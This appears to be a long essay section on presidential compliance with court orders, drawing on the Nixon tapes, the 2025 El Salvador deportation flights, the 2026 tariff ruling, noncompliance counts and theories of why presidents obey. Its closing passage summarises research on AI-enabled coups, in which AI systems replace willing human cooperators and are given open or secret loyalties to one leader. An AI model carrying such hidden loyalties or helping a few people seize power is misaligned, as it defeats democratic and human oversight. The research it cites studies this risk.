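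Time's *The United States v. Richard M. Nixon, President, et al* (1974) reported that defying the courts seemed certain to lead to Nixon's impeachment in the House and conviction in the Senate. Gerald Ford, Nixon's vice president, conceded that it would create "a whole new ball game". Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who had sympathized with some of Nixon's claims, said he knew of nobody who thought there was a right to defy a final court decree.

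On 24 July the Court ruled eight to zero against Nixon. William Rehnquist, who had worked in Nixon's Justice Department, took no part. Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, wrote that presidents have a privilege to keep their conversations confidential, but that a general interest in confidentiality could not outweigh the need for evidence in a criminal trial. History News Network's *Inside the Supreme Court ruling* reports that Nixon had to hand over the recordings "forthwith". The subpoena was addressed to Nixon himself, so he could not have argued, as Tillman does for Lincoln, that the order bound somebody else.

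Nixon was in California, and eight hours passed before he answered. The White House explained that he had been taking advice on how to announce his compliance, not on whether to comply. John Osborne reported in The New Republic that summer that this account was incomplete. A longtime adviser to Republican presidents had suggested that Nixon announce he was defying the Court to protect the presidency, destroy the remaining tapes in public, and resign. Nixon refused. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, in a passage quoted in Freedom Writing's *Supreme Court* (2014), wrote that St. Clair advised full compliance but that Nixon was not convinced at first and wondered whether he had a constitutional duty to reject the order.

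Nixon had particular reason to worry about a tape from 23 June 1972, six days after the break-in, which recorded him approving a plan to have the CIA get the FBI to drop part of its investigation. He had listened to it in May 1974 and knew that it contradicted what he had been telling the public. On the day of the ruling, Fred Buzhardt, a White House lawyer, listened to it in Washington and reported that it would end Nixon's presidency, even if it did not strictly destroy his legal defense.

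St. Clair announced at about 4:15 p.m. California time that Nixon would comply "in all respects". In his *Statement Announcing Intention To Comply With Supreme Court Decision* (1974), Nixon explained that the Court had recognized executive privilege and that he hoped to strengthen it for later presidents by complying.

Nixon still hoped to comply slowly and told St. Clair that he needed weeks or months to review the tapes first. St. Clair heard the June recording on 30 July and wanted the transcript released at once. Jaworski would get it anyway, and St. Clair feared being accused of hiding evidence, according to Time's *The Unmaking of the President* (1974). The White House published the transcript on 5 August. Two days later three senior Republicans, Senators Barry Goldwater and Hugh Scott and Representative John Rhodes, told Nixon that his position in Congress was hopeless. He announced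 his resignation on 8 August. Their visit explains why he resigned but not why he obeyed the Court, because he had decided to obey two weeks earlier.

### Who Nixon needed

Nixon could have destroyed the tapes with very little help. Somebody with access to them had already erased part of one. He was also willing to tamper with evidence. When Sirica ordered him to produce a dictated recording that he had apparently never made, Nixon asked one of his lawyers, "Why can't we make a new Dictabelt?" Time's *Further Notes on Nixon's Downfall* reports that the lawyer was appalled.

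If presidents obeyed courts only because they need people to carry out their orders, Nixon should have been among the least likely to obey. But to stay in office afterwards, he needed the votes of at least 34 senators, and he could not order them to support him. Buzhardt had heard the June recording and could have testified about it. Even the adviser who proposed burning the evidence assumed Nixon would then have to resign.

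Lincoln's case fits the idea better. His soldiers would hold the gate against the court's marshal, who had only a calling card, and the court could not enforce its order. Willing soldiers explain how Lincoln could disregard Taney, but perhaps not why he did. He also faced one justice sitting alone instead of a unanimous Supreme Court, in the first weeks of a civil war. He had a serious argument that the law was on his side, and Congress later gave him the power he had claimed. Nixon had none of these advantages in July 1974, and he might well have obeyed even with a regiment guarding the tapes.

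## Compliance in 2025 and 2026: the El Salvador flights and the tariff ruling

In March 2025 a judge told officials in Donald Trump's second administration to bring back two planeloads of Venezuelans, but they handed most of the passengers over to a prison in El Salvador. After the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that Trump's emergency tariffs had no legal basis, the government refunded about $100 billion by the end of July.

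### The flights of 15 March 2025

On 14 March 2025 Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president remove citizens of an enemy country in a war or an invasion. He declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, and ordered officials to remove its members. He did not publish the proclamation until the afternoon of Saturday, 15 March. By then officials had moved suspected members from a detention center in Raymondville, Texas, to a nearby airport, and lawyers for five of the men had sued in Washington, at 1:12 that morning.

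The times below come from the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026) and from *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026), a Just Security article highly critical of the administration.

- **9:40 a.m.** James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, barred the government from removing the five men. Officials took them back to detention.
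- **5:00 p.m.** Boasberg opened a hearing on protecting everyone covered by the proclamation. He asked the government's lawyer, Drew Ensign, whether it planned any removals in the next day or two. Ensign did not know, and at 5:22 Boasberg adjourned so that he could find out.
- **5:25 and 5:45 p.m.** Two planes left with detainees on board.
- **About 6:45 p.m.** Boasberg barred the removal of the whole group. He told Ensign that any plane in the air "needs to be returned to the United States", and that the government must comply immediately.
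- **6:48 p.m.** A Justice Department lawyer emailed the agencies that the judge had ordered them to return anyone in the air.
- **7:25 p.m.** Boasberg entered a short written order against "removing members of such class". It did not mention planes.
- **Just after midnight.** The planes landed in El Salvador after a stop in Honduras.

Salvadoran officials refused to take the women and one Nicaraguan man. American officials brought them back to the United States, and could have brought back the others too. More than 100 men removed under the proclamation spent four months in CECOT, a Salvadoran prison, until a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela. Their lawyers say guards regularly beat the men.

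Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) says the planes to El Salvador left after the order. But according to the court's timeline, they were already in the air when the order was issued, and the administration's defense depends on that.

### The spoken order and the written order

The government later named Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, as the official who decided to hand the men over. She acted on advice that her department's acting general counsel passed on from Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, and Emil Bove, a senior official in his office. Blanche and Bove reasoned that Boasberg's written order did not bar the transfer because the men had already left the United States when he issued it. The administration says the written order replaced the spoken one.

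This argument has some merit. A court can punish criminal contempt only if its order was clear, and Boasberg had told the lawyers he would put the order in writing "so you don't have to race to write it down". The written version did not mention people already abroad or specify who should have custody of them. Three appeals judges, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker, have found it too unclear to support a contempt conviction.

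But the written order began "As discussed in today's hearing", and Walker accepted that the spoken order bound the government as soon as Boasberg gave it. If Walker is right, Boasberg dropped the most important part of his order within 40 minutes without telling anyone, even though the order was meant to keep the men within the court's reach.

The government's trial lawyers did not read it that way. At 7:18 p.m. one of them asked the agencies to confirm that the men would stay on the planes, "to avoid contempt". One of the lead lawyers on the case learned of the contrary advice only around midnight. At 8:07 on Sunday morning, when the men were already in prison, he was still reminding officials not to let anyone off the planes.

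Just Security concludes that Blanche and Bove must have known their reading was wrong. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they believed the advice was sound, it is hard to see why they did not discuss it with the lawyers handling the case or have someone ask Boasberg, whose staff had been exchanging emails with the department all day.

The government did not comply with the spoken order. Whether it defied the order depends on what the officials knew, which Boasberg has been trying to investigate. Truman could have used a comparable technicality in 1952, because the injunction named only Sawyer, but he did not.

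The transfer also needed much less cooperation than running the steel mills did. The lawyers who thought it illegal could only send emails, and nobody needed their agreement to fly the planes or unload them.

### Erez Reuveni

The Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni, the acting deputy director of its Office of Immigration Litigation, in April 2025 after he told a Maryland judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake, according to ABC News. Abrego Garcia was a Salvadoran living in Maryland, and an earlier immigration ruling had barred the government from sending him to El Salvador. Axios' *Whistleblower* (2025) reported that the department accused Reuveni of failing to "follow a directive" and to "zealously advocate" for the United States. Reuveni said the department had punished him for doing his job and telling the court the truth.

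In June Reuveni sent a whistleblower complaint to the Senate and to the department's inspector general. He described a meeting on 14 March at which Bove said that planes would leave that weekend. According to a letter from Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bove reportedly said that if a court blocked the removals, the department should consider telling it "fuck you" and ignoring the order. Reuveni also alleged that Bove advised Homeland Security to disregard Boasberg's order because it was not yet in writing. Just Security reports that Ensign also attended the meeting, although he told Boasberg the next day that he did not know of any planned removals.

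Blanche called the first newspaper report of the complaint "disgusting journalism". Senator Grassley's office, speaking for the committee's Republican majority, cited an earlier sworn statement in which another department lawyer recalled an instruction to do "whatever we could properly do" to avoid hampering the removals. The office argued that telling lawyers to avoid an unfavorable order is different from telling them to ignore one.

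That distinction is fair for the meeting on 14 March, when there was no order to ignore, but it does not help explain what officials did after 6:45 the next evening. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni’s Whistleblower Disclosure* (2025), which draws on texts and emails he gave to the committee's senior Democrat, describes his unsuccessful attempts to get the government to obey court orders in three cases, including this one and Abrego Garcia's.

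### The contempt proceedings

The Supreme Court set aside Boasberg's order on 7 April 2025. It held that the men should have filed habeas corpus petitions in Texas, where the government had detained them, instead of suing in Washington. All nine justices also agreed that the government must give such detainees enough notice to go to court before it removes them.

Boasberg continued with contempt proceedings anyway, under the rule the Court applied to John L. Lewis in 1947, that an order binds until a court sets it aside. On 16 April he found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt, and offered to drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men so that they could challenge their removal. Trump had called for Boasberg's impeachment, and Chief Justice Roberts had publicly rejected the call.

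An appeals panel threw out the April finding. In November the full appeals court voted eight to three not to revive it, but several judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). The government then named Noem and supplied sworn statements from her and the lawyers. Boasberg ordered two lawyers, including Reuveni, to testify in person, but a panel halted the hearings.

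On 14 April 2026 the panel voted two to one to order Boasberg to end the contempt inquiry. Rao wrote for the majority that the government had already identified the responsible official, and that he was intruding on high-level deliberations about national security and diplomacy. The full court threw out that ruling on 22 June and agreed to rehear the case (Eakin 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*).

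At the argument on 29 September, Brett Shumate of the Justice Department said that only a prosecutor may investigate a crime. He told the judges that the government "did comply with the order". He suggested that Boasberg refer Noem for prosecution and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reported that most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue. They did not say when they would rule, and there were no reports of a decision by early December. The government is separately appealing an order to help the deported Venezuelans return.

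A referral would go first to the Justice Department, though a judge can appoint another lawyer if the department declines to prosecute. By June 2026 Blanche was acting Attorney General and Trump's nominee for the permanent post, and Bove was a federal appeals judge. Just Security doubts that a criminal trial would be the best response even if the full court allows one, because federal courts have almost never punished executive officials for violating orders outside the courtroom. If so, Sawyer's risk of jail in 1952 was smaller than the law of contempt would suggest.

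### The tariff ruling

Trump imposed his emergency tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the law that Carter used in the Iranian hostage settlement. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, among other things, once he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. He put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

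On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. The Court decided only what the act allows and did not find the tariffs unconstitutional, although some news reports said it had.

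The legal question was narrower than in 1952. Truman had relied on inherent power, but Trump's lawyers conceded that a president has none over tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on the act. The Court therefore did not have to decide how much power a president has when Congress opposes him, the situation in Jackson's third category.

Roberts still quoted Jackson's opinion, in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. He repeated Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under the act are still in force, including the first, over the Iranian hostages. He added that under the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop a president from using the power. Vinson's argument in 1952 had the same weakness.

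Roberts also put Jackson's warning that power could slip through Congress's fingers to a new use, as a reason for courts to expect clear language before they conclude that Congress has given away so much power. Judges would then do some of the guarding that Jackson thought Congress would have to do for itself. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join that part of the opinion because they thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case.

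The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* ranks the tariff ruling beside *Youngstown* as one of the most significant judicial rejections of executive power. The economic stakes justify the comparison, but the ruling offers less guidance than *Youngstown* on what a future president may do without any statute.

### Paying the money back

The tariff ruling immediately removed the emergency tariffs, according to Dreeben's *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs* (2026). It gave no guidance on refunds, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* noted. US Customs and Border Protection set up new refund software, the Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries system (CAPE), where importers file declarations. The first refunds went out around 11 May, 80 days after the decision.

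By 31 July the agency had paid about $100 billion in refunds, including interest, and accepted about $128.7 billion for processing, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026) reports 252,496 declarations and $166 billion collected. Other estimates of the total range from $175 billion to more than $200 billion, so the agency had refunded somewhere between half and two-thirds of the money in just over five months.

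The rest has been slower. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reported that in August the agency delayed the next phase of the system while it made sure the software would not wrongly change other duties. That phase opened on 6 October, according to Newsroom America, which cites the logistics company Flexport. Meanwhile, the Justice Department had appealed, and importers were arguing with the government over how far the trade court's power to issue injunctions extends.

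Truman needed only a letter to Sawyer to return the steel mills. To return the tariffs, the government had to match payments to importers and calculate interest, so a delay could come from technical trouble or from reluctance. A technical reason is plausible for the August delay. The government is also contesting some of what it owes, but it is doing so by appeal, which is a lawful way to resist an order. The refunds also depended more on software than on large numbers of willing workers.

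### Other tariff laws and Section 18

Clark had pointed Truman to Section 18 in his 1952 opinion. Kavanaugh similarly pointed Trump to other statutes, writing in dissent that a president could use them to impose "most if not all" of the same tariffs. Roberts declined to speculate about that, but he listed several of the laws and their limits.

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days. Section 201 of that act allows up to 50 percent, but only after the US International Trade Commission has investigated, held public hearings and reported, and the tariff must start to fall after a year. Section 301 requires the US Trade Representative to investigate and to consult the country concerned. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Secretary of Commerce must first find that imports of a particular product threaten national security.

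By 11 March Dreeben was writing that new tariff frameworks threatened to disrupt trade further. Like Truman, Trump gave up the power the Court had rejected but kept pursuing the policy. Both presidents had to accept conditions they had tried to avoid. Truman had to order steel before he could seize a mill, and the strike ended before he could seize one this way.

### Counting noncompliance

The Associated Press reviewed lawsuits from the Trump administration's first 15 months and reported on 2 May 2026 that district judges had found the administration in violation of their orders in at least 31 of them. That was about one in eight of the cases in which courts had at least temporarily blocked an administration action, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. The cases concerned, among other things, the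 El Salvador flights, billions of dollars in withheld foreign aid, programming at the Voice of America and bond hearings for detained immigrants.

Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits, according to the report carried by Fortune (2026). Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* says that in 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the underlying policy or limited what the district judge could do about the violation. Those rulings give the administration some legal support but do not excuse disobeying orders in the meantime. Justice Department filings have disputed the findings of noncompliance, and Shumate told the appeals court in September that the department always advises officials to comply.

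An earlier Washington Post count produced a much higher rate. Of the 337 lawsuits the Post reviewed, 165 had led to substantive rulings against the administration by mid-July 2025. The administration was accused of defying or frustrating the orders in 57 of those 165, almost 35 percent, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. Because the Post counted plaintiffs' allegations and the Associated Press counted judges' findings, the AP's lower figure is better evidence of actual violations, although it misses any that no judge ruled on.

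Neither figure covers most of the disputes over individual immigrants. The Associated Press also found more than 250 recent lapses in such cases, according to a summary by Particle News, including failures to return seized property and to release people on the date a court had set. *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, Katherine Pompilio's running list for the legal publication Lawfare, draws on press reports, judges' own lists and cases that cite one another. It counts each case once, however many orders the government violated in it. Both counts are therefore minimums, and they do not distinguish deliberate refusals from failures by an overloaded detention system.

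## Why presidents have usually obeyed the courts

Presidents have usually obeyed the courts, even when they badly wanted to win. The table compares seven rulings, and its entries on political strength are rough judgments. In the least known ruling, from 1951, judges ordered Charles Sawyer to hand over the shares of a steamship company, a year before he took charge of the steel mills.

| Case | What the court ruled | Did the president comply? | Whose help defiance needed | Political strength | Legal routes left |
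|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner, 1861 (Lincoln) | A general must bring John Merryman to court | No; the general refused and Lincoln defended him | One fort's garrison | Strong in the North, at the start of a war | Prosecute Merryman, or ask Congress |
| Steamship shares, 1951 (Truman) | Sawyer must hand over the shares | No; officials evaded the order | A few officials and the company's managers | Weak | Settle with the owners |
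| Steel mills, 1952 (Truman) | Sawyer must give up the mills | Yes, the same day | Managers of about 70 companies and half a million workers | Weak, and not running again | Taft-Hartley, Section 18 or a new law |
| Tapes, 1974 (Nixon) | Nixon must hand over recordings | Yes, after eight hours | One or two people | Very weak, with impeachment under way | None |
| Military commissions, 2006 (Bush) | The commissions were unlawful | Yes | Military officers and lawyers | Weak in the polls, but his party held Congress | A new law, passed within four months |
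| El Salvador flights, 2025 (Trump) | Officials must bring the detainees back | No, though officials dispute what the order required | A few officials, flight crews and El Salvador | Strong; new term, and his party held Congress | Ordinary deportation |
| Tariffs, 2026 (Trump) | The emergency tariffs had no legal basis | Yes, with slow refunds | Customs staff and importers | Weaker, but his party held Congress | Several other tariff laws |

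The full Supreme Court ruled against the president in four of these cases, and he complied each time. In the other three, the order came from a lower court or a single justice, and officials resisted. Seven famous cases are not a fair sample, but they suggest that presidents are more likely to obey a ruling from the full Court.

At least one case is a partial exception. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to "facilitate" the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had wrongly sent to El Salvador. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy 2026) describes how senior officials kept saying that he would not come back. In June the government brought him back to face criminal charges.

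### Duty and the government's lawyers

The simplest explanation is that presidents and their officials believe they have to obey. Bradley and Siegel (2026), in *The Supreme Court Under Threat*, trace that belief to tradition, socialization and legal training. Even officials accused of breaking orders rarely claim a right to do so. In a 2025 case about the reach of injunctions, the government's lawyer, questioned by five justices, promised that the government would respect the Supreme Court's judgments. That July a Justice Department official wrote that the administration "has always complied with all court orders". Baude and colleagues call this a gross overstatement but also take it as evidence that officials know open defiance is improper.

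The best evidence about officials below the president comes from *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), a study by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo of what happens when a federal agency disobeys a court. His team searched published and unpublished opinions, mostly from after 1945, and the lists of filings in federal trial courts since about 1990. They also read briefs and archived papers from about 50 of the most important suits and interviewed about a dozen lawyers. They found 82 cases in which a judge had held a federal agency or official in contempt. Since about 1990, people had asked judges to do so roughly once a week.

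Parrillo found that judges were willing to hold agencies in contempt, but that higher courts almost always stopped them from punishing anyone. Judges tried to fine agencies 13 times, and only three small fines survived. In four cases a judge jailed an official or credibly threatened to do so, but nobody spent more than a few hours in custody. The higher courts usually blocked punishment for reasons specific to the case and avoided saying that it was impossible.

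Officials worried about contempt anyway. One told the political scientist Robert Hume, whose interviews Parrillo cites, "If we think there might be a contempt citation, we will back off." Parrillo argues that senior officials fear the shame of a contempt finding because they live among lawyers, legislators and journalists who expect them to obey courts.

Government lawyers make the shame of disobeying a court more effective. Most agencies can appear in court only through the Justice Department, whose career litigators face the same judges for years and want those judges to believe them. An agency cannot fire these lawyers for urging it to comply, but the department can, as it did with Erez Reuveni in 2025.

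Judges normally presume that officials have acted properly unless there is evidence that they have not. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 in which the administration's conduct gave judges reason to drop that presumption. A government that loses this presumption also loses much of the benefit of having lawyers whom judges trust.

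Parrillo's findings have limits. Most of his cases concern agencies that were late with a regulation or withheld documents, which is rarely what a president cares about most. Shame can also lead an agency to comply in form only. In 1984 a judge held William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt for missing a deadline to limit radioactive emissions. The agency's scientific advisers had said the proposed limits had no scientific basis, so it issued limits higher than the industry's existing emissions. Parrillo also warns that shame could weaken if disobedience became common, or if a party's supporters dismissed every finding against their own side.

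The steamship case is a harder test of the duty explanation because it involved the same president and the same secretary as the steel case. During the Depression, the Dollar family gave the government most of the shares in its shipping line in exchange for release from a debt. The company later repaid the debt, and the family sued to get the shares back. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1950 that the shares had been only security for the debt. The Supreme Court turned down three government petitions for review.

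Truman told Sawyer to do what he could to keep the company, and Justice Department lawyers helped him. Sawyer delivered the share certificates in March 1951 but did not sign them over, and his officials voted the shares against the family at the next shareholders' meeting. The department also filed a new suit in San Francisco, in the name of the United States, and got an injunction against the transfer.

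On 18 May the appeals court held Sawyer and several other officials in contempt and gave them five days to comply or go to jail. With two days left, Chief Justice Vinson suspended the sanctions. Robert Jackson protested that the Court had insisted on complete obedience when the miners' union was in contempt four years earlier. The case continued until June 1952, when the family settled for half of the shares. Truman returned the steel mills that same month.

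Truman's belief in a duty to obey cannot by itself explain why he returned the mills within hours. He may have felt bound only by a Supreme Court decision on the merits, which he never got in the steamship case. His lawyers may also have persuaded him that their maneuvers were legal. Either way, officials' sense of their duty to a court depends heavily on what government lawyers tell them, and in 1951 those lawyers were designing the evasion.

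### The political price

Truman was in a poor position to start a constitutional fight in June 1952. Gallup had put his approval at 22 percent in February. He was not running again, but in the November election his party would have to defend whatever he did. Democrats had majorities in both houses, but many southern Democrats voted with the Republicans, and some members of Congress already wanted to impeach him.

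Nixon's position was worse than Truman's. In July 1974 impeachment was under way, and only about a quarter of the public approved of him. He is the clearest case of a president who obeyed the courts because defying them would have led to his removal, although obeying led to his resignation.

The political explanation also fits the flights, since Trump was two months into a new term and his party controlled Congress. But Truman was already unpopular in 1951 when he let his officials evade the steamship order, in a dispute over shares that few voters were following. Trump gave up the emergency tariffs in February 2026 even though his party still held Congress. The political damage from defying a court seems to depend on how many people notice and which court has ruled, as well as on how popular the president is.

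A president also has longer-term reasons to want strong courts. Bradley and Siegel point out that courts enforce federal law for him, lend legitimacy to his disputed policies, and protect his party after it loses power. Nixon gave a reason of this kind when he complied. These benefits come slowly, though, so a president in a hurry may not value them.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, take the political explanation furthest. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that the separation of powers no longer restrains presidents much, because Congress acts too slowly and knows too little, so it hands over broad powers, and judges defer when the stakes are high. In a passage quoted by Healy, a critic of the book, they write that "the legally constrained executive is now a historical curiosity". They argue that politics still restrains presidents, who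 need votes and public trust and sometimes limit their own power to earn that trust, for example by appointing members of the other party.

The title of Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound* overstates their argument. Samples notes in *After The Rule Of Law* that they think politics still constrains the president. University of Chicago Magazine introduced their work through Truman, who complained that he spent all day trying to persuade people, yet authorized the takeover of the steel mills. The steel case fits their argument fairly well, because the Court ruled against an unpopular president after most newspapers had condemned the seizure.

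Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, and Pildes (2012), in *How Much Does Law Constrain the President?*, argue that legal and political restraints on presidents are connected. A president who seems to be acting illegally loses credibility with the public and with Congress, so acting legally helps keep him politically strong. Some officials also care about the law for its own sake.

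The replies are persuasive on the cases here. Republicans in Congress stood by Nixon through a year of damaging news but expected to abandon him if he defied the Supreme Court, which makes little sense if voters and senators care only about results. Posner and Vermeule can correctly answer that the Senate would have removed him and that the Court could not have, but this doesn't explain why a ruling by eight judges would have changed so many senators' votes.

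### Weingast's model

Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast offers one explanation in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can survive the anger of one group if the others stay out of it, so he respects limits on his power only when he expects the groups to resist together. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because the ruler obeys them out of self-interest.

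In an example of the model with invented payoffs, two groups, A and B, each have 10 as long as the ruler respects the limits. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. The ruler then tries to take 4 from A.

| What the groups do | A | B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Only A resists | 5 | 10 | +4 |
| Only B resists | 6 | 9 | +4 |
| Both resist | 9 | 9 | −5 |

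If this happens only once, B does better by staying out, because it keeps 10 instead of 9. A knows this and gives up, since resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6. The ruler gets his 4, although he would have backed off if he had expected both groups to fight.

B has a reason to help A only if the ruler might target B next. Suppose the ruler will leave both groups alone if they defeat him now, but will later take 4 from B with probability *p* if he succeeds. B loses 1 today by joining A but avoids an expected loss of 4*p* later, so it should join if *p* is greater than one quarter. The ruler can make B less likely to join by sharing what he takes. If he gives B 1 of the 4, B loses 2 by joining A instead of 1, and should join only if *p* is greater than one half.

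Even if group B is willing to resist, it has to know that group A will too, and both have to agree that the ruler has crossed a line. Groups with different interests will usually disagree about that. A constitution or a pact between rival groups can set the line in advance, and a court can announce publicly that the ruler has crossed it. Everyone then hears this at the same time and knows that the others have heard it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) extends the idea of coordination to legal order in general.

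In the steel case, the companies were the group whose rights the president violated, and the steelworkers came close to being the group he rewarded for its support, since Truman hoped to give them a raise out of what he took. Managers, members of Congress, banks and newspapers learned from the ruling that the seizure was illegal, though it did not turn the workers against the seizure. In 1974, Nixon relied on the support of Republicans in Congress, and a unanimous ruling written by his own appointee gave them a reason to abandon him that did not depend on agreeing with Democrats.

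The model also helps explain why officials resisted orders from lower courts. One trial judge's order is a weaker signal than a Supreme Court decision because a higher court may reverse it. After the El Salvador flights, Trump and some Republicans in Congress wanted to impeach judges who had ruled against the administration. The deported Venezuelans had little support among the president's voters, and to most of group B the order sounded like something the other side wanted.

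The model leaves out the officials, who face their own coordination problem. Parrillo notes that disobedience would require joint action, which is hard to organize when everyone expects obedience. An official does not want to be the only one in contempt, but has less to fear from ignoring a judge if colleagues are likely to do the same.

### Willing hands and other legal routes

In all three cases of resistance, a few people could do what the president wanted. Soldiers kept a gate shut, officials left certificates unsigned, and planes already in the air flew on. In the steel case, defiance would have required the cooperation of managers and workers across an industry, as well as the five conditions Neustadt listed for a self-executing order. To keep collecting tariffs after the 2026 ruling, the government would have needed importers to keep paying money that courts would have ordered it to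 return.

Defying a court is much easier when only a few people have to help, but Nixon and Bush needed few people and still obeyed. The need for cooperation can make defiance useless, as it probably would have in 1952, but it does not explain why a president obeys when he could get away with defiance.

Losing in court also hurts a president less if he can pursue the same policy in another way. The rulings against Bush, Trump and Truman rejected their methods but left them some hope of reaching their goals, because they could use other laws or ask Congress for a new one.

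The idea that presidents obey because they have other ways to reach their goals fits Bush and Trump well, but Truman less well. He disliked all his remaining options, and giving up the mills meant an immediate strike. The idea fails for Nixon, who obeyed although he had no other way to keep the tapes secret. It also fails for the deportation flights. The government could have kept the men in custody and deported them under ordinary immigration law, but officials preferred to finish the transfer that night. Presidents who want immediate results may not be willing to use an alternative that takes months.

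Bradley and Siegel think that courts sometimes deliberately make a loss less damaging to the president. A court can rule that he may not act alone and say in the same opinion that Congress could authorize him to act. Black said this in 1952, but he believed it as a matter of law, so it doesn't prove he was trying to limit the damage to Truman.

### Orders that judges did not give

Judges may also avoid giving orders they expect a president to ignore. Suppose a president would obey adverse rulings in six disputes out of ten. If judges can guess which six, and find a reason not to rule against him in the other four, he will have obeyed all six rulings against him.

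There is evidence that the Supreme Court has avoided conflict by ruling for a president who might have defied it. In 1935 the Court considered whether the government could cancel promises to pay debts in gold, and Franklin Roosevelt had prepared a plan in case he lost. The government won. In 1942 the Court heard the case of German saboteurs whom Roosevelt wanted a military commission to try. Attorney General Francis Biddle told two justices he was "apprehensive" that Roosevelt would execute the men whatever the Court did, and one of the two, Owen Roberts, told the other justices. The Court let the trial go on. It is not certain that the threat of defiance changed the result in either case, since the justices also had legal reasons to rule for the government.

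If, as Parrillo's study suggests, higher courts block nearly every fine and jail term against officials, officials almost never get the chance to refuse one. In the steamship case, Jackson complained that his colleagues' delay made the Court look indifferent to official disobedience. When Truman obeyed the Court a year later, the Court had recently avoided testing whether his Commerce Secretary would go to jail.

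Courts can also write orders that a reluctant president can comply with. Bradley and Siegel list narrow opinions, delay, unanimity and mild remedies among the Supreme Court's ways of protecting itself. They suspect the Court used several of these in 2025, for example when it set aside Boasberg's order but still required notice before any more removals. In Abrego Garcia's case, it left "facilitate" vague enough that the government could do very little for two months without clearly disobeying.

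It is hard to prove that the Court rules narrowly to avoid being defied, because a narrow ruling may simply be the correct one. The Court has also ruled against presidents without knowing whether they would obey. It did so in Nixon's case, though all eight justices took care to rule unanimously. The political scientist Keck notes that in 2026 the Court ruled against Trump on both tariffs and birthright citizenship.

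Legal scholars disagree about whether this caution protects the courts. *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court*, published in the legal newsletter Executive Functions, adopts Bradley and Siegel's view that the Court has to protect itself as well as decide cases, and describes the start of Trump's second term as a threat to the Court. In *The Court Against the Courts*, Vladeck argues that the Court has instead weakened trial judges, turning them into something like assistants to the justices.

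Vladeck's criticism matters because almost every order against a president starts with a trial judge. Vermeule has argued that Trump should disobey some trial judges' orders, and that doing so would vindicate the Supreme Court. A president who follows that advice could obey every Supreme Court ruling while ignoring the judges who hear most of the cases.

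## If carrying out an order needed no willing workers

The officials who resisted courts in 1861, 1951 and 2025 needed only a few willing people. With AI, a few people could be enough to carry out almost any order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this worry at length. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, also discusses the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

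Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers could do much of that work instead, so a leader would need far fewer people to agree with him. Davidson's team thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are the most likely to try to seize power this way, even in an established democracy. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could give the systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use.

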